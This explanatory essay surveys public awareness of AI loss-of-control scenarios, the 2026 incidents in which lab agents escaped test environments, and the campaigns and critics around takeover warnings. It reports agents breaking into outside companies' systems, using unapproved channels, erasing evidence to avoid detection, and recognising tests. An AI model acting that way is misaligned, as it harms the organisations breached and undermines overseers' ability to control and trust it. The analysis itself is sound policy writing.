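# Public and Consumer Awareness of Scenarios in Which AI Escapes Human Control

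## The loss-of-control scenario and what it means to be aware of it

In the debate about AI, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down systems whose actions matter greatly. The worry is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing. The report surveys the research and had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

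For decades, the idea was mostly confined to specialists and science fiction. Pollsters and parliaments have since taken it up, and a burst of viral warnings in September 2026 introduced it to many people who had not sought it out. It has also entered the law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents, and to the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which requires them to assess the risk. What consumers and policymakers know and believe about the scenario therefore bears on both existing and future rules.

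### A chain of four claims

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Spelled out for someone new to the subject, and with the failure of human correction added, the scenario is a chain:

1. AI systems come to surpass their makers in the abilities on which keeping control depends.
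2. The systems pursue aims that differ from the ones their makers intended.
3. They can act in the world, beyond producing text for a person to read.
4. People fail to notice, or fail to correct the systems in time.

Writers disagree about how capable an AI must be to escape human control. Some mean superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Others require less. Stix and colleagues note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition needs only a "sufficiently capable machine". The abilities that matter in an AI system are fairly specific and include planning far ahead, deceiving overseers, recognising when it is being tested, and copying itself to other computers. A system could have these abilities and still be poor at many other tasks.

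The claim about aims does not require a system to be malicious or conscious. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing out its goals line by line, and what it learns can differ from what they meant. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call such a mismatch misalignment. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument that a misaligned system might resist correction because any system, whatever its goal, will usually get further by acquiring resources, preserving itself and fending off interference.

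Whether a system can act depends on what people connect it to. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to act. An agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) may have internet access, a budget for computing power and permission to run code, and companies have commercial reasons to grant all of these. Finally, people can correct a system only if they notice a problem. Models now regularly recognize test prompts as tests, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use.

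The scenario fails if any one of its steps does, and sceptics doubt different steps. Some argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Two people who both reject the scenario may therefore agree on little else. The evidence does not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that threat models associate with loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible". That is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and the evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025. There is therefore no agreed expert figure for judging whether the public's beliefs are right.

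### Sudden takeover, gradual handover and misuse

The chain of events described so far suggests a sudden event, in which a capable system escapes human control and people find out too late. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the newer gradual scenarios, attributes this conventional picture to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, among others.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control gradually, without a sudden takeover or an AI plotting against them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without human work. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and workers spend those wages on what they want. If AI does the work better and more cheaply,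 firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that do not. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. These changes reinforce each other, since companies that gain economic power can use it to shape policy and opinion. In the end, people can no longer steer anything important, though nobody attacked them and each AI system may have done exactly what its owner asked.

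Kulveit and colleagues count this outcome as an existential catastrophe, using the term to cover both human extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Their argument depends on whether institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed, and no historical case exists to test this.

Many researchers call the sudden kind "active" loss of control and the gradual kind "passive", though the two pairs of terms do not match perfectly. A House of Lords Library briefing, written for a debate on 8 January 2026, says that passive loss of control can occur when the machine's decisions become too fast or too complex to check, or when people trust them too much. A person can find this believable and still think a machine takeover absurd. Answers to a poll question about "losing control of AI" do not show which kind respondents had in mind.

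Misuse, which is harm that people deliberately do with AI, is separate from loss of control. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes scams, surveillance and influence operations by customers the company had caught. Loss of control would remain a problem even if every user were honest, so the remedies differ. A company can ban a fraudster's account, but there is no equivalent remedy when the harmful plan originates in the AI system. The two problems would overlap if someone deliberately built or instructed an AI system to escape human control.

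Even specialists use the term loosely. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, an AI policy practitioner complains that the concept is "poorly defined to date". Some definitions include a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain; "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They worry that without such a scale, officials will raise false alarms over small events and the public will come to treat the large ones as fantasy.

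### The warnings of 2023 and the incidents of 2026

Two documents from 2023 brought the scenario into general news. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In the letter, the institute also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. No leading laboratory paused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, so someone could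 know it by heart without knowing any of the steps in the loss-of-control scenario.

For the next three years, the public case rested largely on argument and laboratory experiments. That changed in the summer of 2026, when one developer after another disclosed that its AI agents had left test environments and entered outside organisations' computer systems.

OpenAI came first, on 21 July. It had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, communicated with one another through unapproved channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, largely to find answers to the test. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

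Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described Claude models gaining access to the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth case, from January. In all four, the instructions for the exercise stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first treated the events mainly as operational failures. In September it called the behaviour misaligned because the models had tended to discount evidence that their targets were real and had continued recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

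According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta disclosed a similar case in the first week of August, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that agents in its own tests had engaged in potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, observed that Google had been one of the few large developers without such a disclosure until it made one on 18 September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May and, according to Google, stopped when it found they were real.

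These events fall well short of the full scenario. People regained control in every case, and most of the events look like deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. The tests also ran with some of the usual safeguards off. But parts of the chain did occur. The agents did things their makers did not want, their actions reached the outside world, and in OpenAI's case unauthorised communication had begun in May, two months before the company understood what was happening. In February Bengio and colleagues judged that agents lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous operation. That reassurance is now out of date, since the runs in Anthropic's cases each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

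The public's impression of these incidents depended on who described them. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle used the word "rogue" in its headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Google, by contrast, did not consider its case misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), and the firm that ran the test blamed human error in setting it up.

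### From hearing about it to ranking it first

Strictly, awareness means having heard of the scenario. Pollsters and commentators often also use the word to mean being able to explain the scenario, thinking it likely, worrying about it, or ranking it above other issues. Ruth, an imagined respondent, is a 48-year-old nurse who saw the Hugging Face story on the evening news.

| What the question measures | Question | Ruth's answer |
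|---|---|---|
| Having heard of it (awareness) | Have you heard about AI escaping human control? | Yes, several times this summer |
| Being able to explain it | How would that happen? | Hackers get hold of it, or it wakes up and decides it hates us |
| Thinking it likely | How likely is it in your lifetime? | One chance in twenty, perhaps |
| Worrying about it (concern) | How worried are you? | Very |
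| Ranking it above other issues (salience) | Which issues will decide your vote? | Rent, hospital staffing, her son's school |

Ruth's answers are consistent with one another. A one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe is a fair reason to be very worried, since people insure their houses against much smaller odds. Her explanation is poor because it confuses misuse with a machine that has feelings, and the chain needs neither, but people also worry about many illnesses they can't explain. A real worry that a pollster brings up can also disappear by polling day. A newspaper could present Ruth as alarmed, sceptical or indifferent, depending on which row it printed.

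People don't necessarily move through the rows in order. An engineer might explain every link in the scenario, think it more likely than not, and feel little concern. Officials vary in the same way. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, expressed concern without claiming that the event was likely. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but called it reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

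A regulator who hears that the public is "aware" of the danger therefore learns very little unless told which row and which scenario are meant. Even then, people who have thought hard about AI policy disagree about what regulators should do with that awareness. Some would spread the warning further, because they doubt that governments will act on a danger few voters have in mind. Some think that stories of takeover mislead the public and draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Others want officials to consider public fear without letting it determine the rules.

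## The case for warning the public and lawmakers first

Three nonprofit organisations have made the fullest case for warning the public and lawmakers. ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, largely by briefing members of parliament one at a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has researched advanced AI for more than two decades. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published a popular book on the danger in 2025. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter that asked for a pause.

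They argue that superintelligence could kill everyone and may be only years away. The companies building it won't stop on their own, so only law can stop them, and since a ban in one country leaves the others free to continue, the law must eventually become a treaty. Such a treaty would be costly, and governments accept costs like that only when many people know about the problem. Awareness therefore has to come first. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's plan for expanding its work, call basic awareness the "primary bottleneck". (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

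### From the danger to the treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they add that this is not hyperbole. The title works well as a public message because people who know nothing else about the subject can repeat it, and because it implies that no one should build superintelligence, not even a responsible company. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that made a video about the book, the two men spent decades on research, concluded that their work would come too late, and turned to communication.

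People inside the companies support a weaker claim. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Kraus reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and thinks its case depends on matters nobody has settled. A one-in-ten chance would still justify a strong warning, but it may not be enough to keep countries committed to a treaty.

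The claim that developers won't stop on their own has better support. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That same week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race. OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company can stop for a while, but one that stopped for good would mostly hand the lead to its competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said in the same Axios report that technology companies often lobby against what they publicly ask for, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

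The campaigners disagree about where the law should begin. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, MIRI's leaders say a ban by one country would be of little use because work would continue elsewhere until someone succeeded. Aguirre (2026), the Future of Life Institute's president, wants every country to act at once. His *Statement*, a response to that year's UN General Assembly, asked for licences, criminal liability for executives, a halt to AI that improves itself, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition.

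Miotti and colleagues put awareness ahead of all this because of how they think governments behave. Ministries, they say, rarely take a bold position and pursue it to its logical end. Officials respond to colleagues, advisers and relatives, to the news, to legislators, and to polls that hint at the next election's result. A ban would slow general-purpose AI and sacrifice economic and military advantages, so officials need to feel pressure from many sides, because they can ignore a single faction.

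Miotti and colleagues argue that the awareness must also be specifically about extinction, because people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures. They compare this to environmentalism, a hugely prominent movement that, in their view, has mostly failed to reach its goals because it lacks focus, and that often opposes nuclear power. The US midterm elections of November 2026 illustrate the gap between disliking AI and knowing about the extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute gave its verdict in the title of Kleinman's *Statement: The pro-human movement is winning* (2026), and in a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But some voters may be angry about a data centre without ever having heard of superintelligence, and by ControlAI's standard they are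 not yet aware.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want campaigners to talk openly about extinction. In a web supplement to the book, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they argue that people notice when an advocate is pushing a secondary issue, that officials respond better to candour, and that fixing deepfakes would not address superintelligence. They also doubt there is time to move people gradually from familiar problems to the threat of superintelligence.

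The theory of government behaviour is too strong as a general rule. California and the European Union both wrote loss of control into their rules without a mass movement demanding it. Those rules cost far less than the ban ControlAI wants, so the theory may still hold for a ban.

A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum version of the ControlAI plan, objected that the obstacle is conflicting interests, not ignorance. Miotti and colleagues reply that almost nobody wants to die, so the usual conflict between interest groups should be weak here. That reply applies only to people who already believe the warning. People who stand to profit from AI have an incentive to believe the odds of catastrophe are small. Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, also expects the industry to lobby harder as it gets closer to superintelligence.

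### How private worry becomes common knowledge

Suppose sixty members of a parliament privately worry about superintelligence, but each assumes the others would laugh. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. All sixty are aware of the risk, but nothing happens because they lack common knowledge, which is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, so that people can act on it together. ControlAI's campaign is designed to create this common knowledge.

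In September 2024 the organisation began asking British parliamentarians to sign a short statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who ran the briefings, describes how support grew to over 100 parliamentarians by February 2026.

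The first signatures were the hardest to win. Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and an early supporter had no colleague to point to if a newspaper mocked the idea. Support grew steadily, briefing by briefing, from about ten supporters to between 40 and 50. After that, each new supporter took less effort to win. Existing supporters introduced ControlAI to colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and more constituents wrote to their MPs through the campaign's email tool. Eventually, public statements drew in people whom ControlAI had never contacted.

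Private agreement would not have had this effect, because an MP who agrees in a meeting changes one mind at most and nobody else finds out. García Martínez calls a public stance a "verifiable signal" that the signatory understands the issue, cares about it and wants others to know. The next MP takes a smaller risk by signing because the list already has trusted names from several parties. The list also helps abroad. Miotti says that in Canada, Germany and the United States his staff could open by mentioning dozens of British lawmakers. In *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, the campaign group Ekō similarly tells ordinary citizens that their signatures give "brave lawmakers a political mandate".

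García Martínez's account is an organiser's recollection, without a comparison group. She herself credits two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI, and either could have produced some of the acceleration. The statement the MPs signed asks for binding regulation, not the ban ControlAI wants, so the signatures make common knowledge of their support for a weaker measure than the treaty requires. García Martínez says conversations moved on to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue.

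MIRI's leaders apply the same logic to a march in Washington that will happen only if 100,000 people pledge to attend, so nobody has to risk marching in a small crowd. The march's web page has shown 1,056 pledges, about one per cent of the target. At that point, removing the risk of being early had not been enough to attract the numbers needed.

ControlAI says most people have never heard of the danger, while the Future of Life Institute says most people already agree with its position. In October 2025 the institute launched a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reported the institute's own poll alongside the statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence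 before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the institute wanted to create common knowledge of who opposes the rush. Both groups can be right, because people can agree with a sentence in a poll without having thought about the subject before. But people who haven't heard of the danger need it explained, whereas the institute's approach is to publicize opinions people already hold.

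### Awareness without a next step

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing by García Martínez to ask what an MP could do: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." An MP can press a minister about a bus route but has no individual control over an AI laboratory. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a related objection about the public, citing research by Trippenbach and colleagues on psychological barriers that make the extinction message hard to act on.

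García Martínez accepted the point and now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers citizens tools for contacting a representative in one to three minutes. These give people something to do, but most of the tasks involve making someone else aware. They help only if the message eventually reaches someone who can negotiate or legislate, which is why ControlAI also wants to draft bills and brief ministries.

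### Whether alarm feeds a race

The warning contains two claims, that superintelligence could overpower any state and that nobody could control it. A leader who believes only the first has a reason to build it before a rival does. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a race towards superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), yet the administration has largely resisted binding rules. These examples show that officials can hear the warning and still want to win the race, but they don't prove that warnings caused the racing, since money and military rivalry would encourage it anyway.

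Even people who are convinced of the danger disagree about what to do. Hubinger puts the odds of extinction above one in ten and still defends his employer as trying its best. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe safety advocates as divided between persuading developers to stop and making sure the most responsible ones lead.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* that it makes no difference who wins, because no builder using present methods could make the machine do what they intended. A leader who understood this would have no more reason to race than to jump off a cliff first. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they concede that a government might gamble if it expected a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, though they think those odds are wrong. But a government that accepted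 Hubinger's figure would be closer to that position than to that of a leader who expects certain death.

What a government thinks its rival will do may matter even more. If American officials believe that China will build superintelligence regardless, and that it is equally dangerous in anyone's hands, they won't expect holding back to make Americans much safer. That changes only if each government fears the outcome and knows that the other does too. ControlAI's methods can't readily produce this common knowledge between states. Miotti and colleagues put the G7 first because it contains the most powerful countries they are confident of influencing democratically, and China isn't a member. They hope that China will decide a ban serves its own interests, or that a coalition will be strong enough to deter it. If neither happens, a campaign that alarms only one side could make the race worse.

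### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

The campaigners think a ban is enforceable because building the most capable AI takes a large industrial operation. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) notes that almost all the most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and that satellites can spot data centres that use as much power as a small city. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification at its centre because the parties do not trust each other. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft agreement requires monitoring of any training run that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations and forbids any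 above 10²⁴.

Its supporters admit difficulties. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make the operation too small to monitor, perhaps within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might require military force, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

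Their nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. They point out that the world has avoided large-scale nuclear war for eighty years, and that even North Korea, which built its bombs in violation of international law, has not used them. Arms control could survive North Korea because a country can have a bomb without using it. If the book is right, building a superintelligence is itself catastrophic, so one successful violation would be enough to cause disaster.

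Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation and now at OpenAI, raised another problem, according to Marketing AI Institute. He argued that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without first building it, so a ban that lasts until safety is proved would need an officially approved builder. He thought this would be the worst possible arrangement. Miotti leaves open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, but says a ban must come first either way and would need constant upkeep.

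### Warnings that come too early

A false alarm can make people ignore the next one. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a long-running dispute between MIRI and more cautious reformers, who fear that the field will lose its standing with governments and universities if it talks bluntly about extinction. Critics can cite past warnings. Kraus recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem. A year later the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on training more powerful AI systems. Companies went on to build much stronger ones, and no catastrophe followed.

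Yudkowsky and Soares respond by asking, "If the alarm is not sounded now, then when?" They note that the heads of AI companies have said systems could outperform human researchers within one to four years, and that policymakers cannot know this is wrong. People lose some trust in those who warn early, but a late warning is useless. The book's central claim also gives no date, so a decade without disaster would not refute it, though the public might still tire of hearing it.

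Exaggerating what has already happened is a more avoidable risk. After the summer's incidents, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot, a phrase that presents the events as a sign of what might come. Aguirre went further, saying that the companies "have already lost control of their products". But people regained control in each known case, and an official who checks Aguirre's claim may also discount the larger warning about the future.

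### What would have to be true

Miotti and colleagues give their plan about a 10 per cent chance of producing an international ban on a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent on $500 million, though they call these figures mostly gut feeling. For the plan to succeed, human extinction from AI would have to become, among other things, one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries. The governments leading the effort would have to understand the danger correctly and act on it. The United States and China would also have to join, or the coalition would have to be strong enough to deter those that stayed out.

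The case for warning people *first* also depends on awareness being scarcer than anything else a treaty requires. If inspectors cannot reliably detect dangerous training, or if the United States and China cannot trust each other whatever their citizens think, then a persuaded government has no workable treaty to sign, and additional money would do more good if spent on verification or diplomacy. The danger must also be close enough that governments can't wait for clearer evidence, yet far enough away that a campaign can win over several countries and those countries can negotiate a treaty before cheaper computing makes violations impossible to spot.

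## The case that takeover stories mislead the public

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", whose speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Campaigners count it as a success when a senator raises this threat in public. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast on AI hype, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the panel as the latest step in his "descent into doomerism". Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, have long argued that takeover stories misinform the public.

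Critics of takeover stories make four complaints: the evidence for takeover is thin, the stories distract from harm AI already causes, they help AI companies, and fear itself hurts people. Someone can accept one complaint and reject the rest, so each needs its own answer. For example, even if someone proved that AI could escape control, AI companies might still benefit from saying so.

### Thin evidence

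Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), researchers at the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wanted to know what academics take for granted when they write about AI escaping control. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly work, for publications that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They got 233 results, which fell to 188 after they removed duplicates, 110 after they read the abstracts, and 81 after they read the papers in full. At least two of the three researchers read each of the final 81 papers.

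Many of the papers treat AI development as a contest with humans and take victory at chess, or a high score on a benchmark, as a sign of general ability. Many also define dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness and assume that machines will develop it. One paper predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Dates and probabilities are common. One author puts the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look like measurements. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which any future AI would depend. The three researchers conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", a historian's term for problems it would be nice to have, than to futures policymakers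 should prioritise.

The review is good evidence that much of the academic writing is careless, and weaker evidence about the danger itself. It mostly uses "many" or "a considerable proportion" where a count would be more useful. The loss-of-control scenario doesn't require a conscious machine, so a poor paper about sentient robots does not refute it. The search left out preprints and company reports, where much of the experimental work on AI behaviour appears, and was done almost two years before the incidents of summer 2026. Bareis and colleagues say that the two databases miss some of the views in the field. Some later work supplies what they found missing. For example, the gradual scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues is about wages, taxes and competition between firms.

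A second critique goes to the reasoning. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes on the idea that almost any AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Power would help many kinds of agent to reach their goals.
2. Many kinds of agent would therefore pursue power.
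3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Defenders of the idea usually argue for the first claim, but the takeover scenario depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To attempt a takeover, an AI would have to lack such scruples almost entirely. Ordinary misalignment is not enough, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

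Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad tried this scenario on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it replied that it would not do this.

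He also examines an attempt to prove the point mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent with more options tends to be better placed to achieve whatever it values. Suppose an agent can be in any of eight states, one of which is "switched off", and it switches itself off because it gives that state the highest value, 3. Shuffling the eight values among the states will in many cases move the 3 to a state the agent can reach only by staying on. Because "off" leads nowhere else, the shuffles that favor shutting down never outnumber those that favor staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured from this that highly capable agents would resist shutdown and gather resources at others' expense.

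Thorstad mainly objects that developers don't choose an agent's values by shuffling them among outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but nothing about his upbringing made that swap likely, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has many options, so by the same mathematics agents should tend to go there. Either the danger has a trivial fix, or counting options is little help in predicting what a sophisticated agent will do.

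Thorstad concludes that governments are giving the danger from AI more attention than the arguments for it justify, but none of these criticisms is an argument that AI is safe.

Part of the answer comes from events after his paper, which dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents that summer's incidents as real cases of what had been theoretical arguments. According to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, two investigations found that the agents had knowingly broken OpenAI's rules and erased evidence of their work to avoid detection. That makes GPT-4o's polite refusal less reassuring, because a model that can explain why an act is wrong may do it anyway. But the agents were trying to do well on a test, so their behavior supports Thorstad's second claim, that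 AI systems will seek access nobody gave them, much more than his third.

Campaigners can also answer that a warning doesn't require proof. Limited evidence is enough to justify a duty to report incidents, but an international ban enforced by military force needs much more.

### Distraction from present harms

Bender told *National Geographic* that today's AI tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that immediate risks concern her more. The immediate risks critics usually have in mind are biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs, police use of AI against vulnerable groups, and a few companies' control of infrastructure that everyone else relies on.

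Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of takeover would make these problems worse because politicians and the public have limited attention, and focusing on one possible future "inevitably" takes attention from another future or a present problem. They give the example of California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Critics said bills of this kind steered the American debate towards speculative threats and away from immediate ones.

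The usual version of the claim is too vague to test because it doesn't specify whose attention shifts or how they would otherwise have used it. It implies at least three separate predictions.

| Whose attention | What the distraction claim predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | People who read a takeover warning worry less about bias, fraud or job loss than similar people who didn't read one | Their worry about present harms stays level or rises |
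| Newsrooms | Outlets that run more takeover stories cut their coverage of present harms compared with similar outlets | Coverage of both grows |
| Legislatures | Lawmakers who take up the takeover risk pass fewer or weaker rules on present harms than they otherwise would | They pass as many, or more |

Researchers have tested the prediction about individuals in experiments, but their results can't settle the one about legislatures, because a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, whereas a reader can take on a new worry without giving up an old one.

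The claim is most plausible when applied to salience. ControlAI wants extinction to become one of the ten most salient issues in several countries. That would push another issue out of the top ten, though that issue could as easily be fuel prices as algorithmic bias. Campaigners who follow Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to talk about extinction rather than deepfakes are asking lawmakers to spend time on extinction, so the critics are right that the issues compete for attention.

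Yet concern about present harms can also draw attention to takeover risks. García Martínez named the spread of sexualised deepfakes as one reason British parliamentarians became readier to listen to her about extinction. Some remedies also address both kinds of risk. An outside auditor with access to a model could check it both for bias and for an ability to break into computers, and a law that makes developers liable for damage could cover both familiar and futuristic harms. Concern about either problem helps such measures pass. But the critics have the better case where the problems need different laws, such as one to address job losses and another to ban superintelligence.

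### Who profits from fear

In the interview that Tech Policy Lab summarises, Bender also said that when companies talk about AI, they are really asking venture capitalists for money. A product that might overthrow humanity sounds worth investing in. Bareis and colleagues argue that when the firms that build AI also warn that it could get out of control, journalists and politicians are certain to pay attention, and that some of these firms own the social media platforms on which the warnings spread.

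In February 2026, critics of takeover stories had an easy target in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of singularity", the supposed point at which AI improvement escapes human control. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) pointed out in *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype* that agents could post there only after a person gave them access.

The Hugging Face break-in was harder to dismiss because it was an actual intrusion at a real company. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, accepted that it happened but objected to how it was described. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering practice would have prevented it. She argues that talk of machines going rogue helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its models look unstoppable.

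Casey Newton, a technology journalist, answers a cruder version of this argument in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Commenters had told him the whole affair was a marketing stunt. He replied that this would be a strange way to advertise, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, hadn't noticed for several days and had ended up with law enforcement involved. OpenAI's safety policy also commits it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has suitable safeguards, so boasting about this skill could seriously hurt the company. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is relevant to an argument about who gains.

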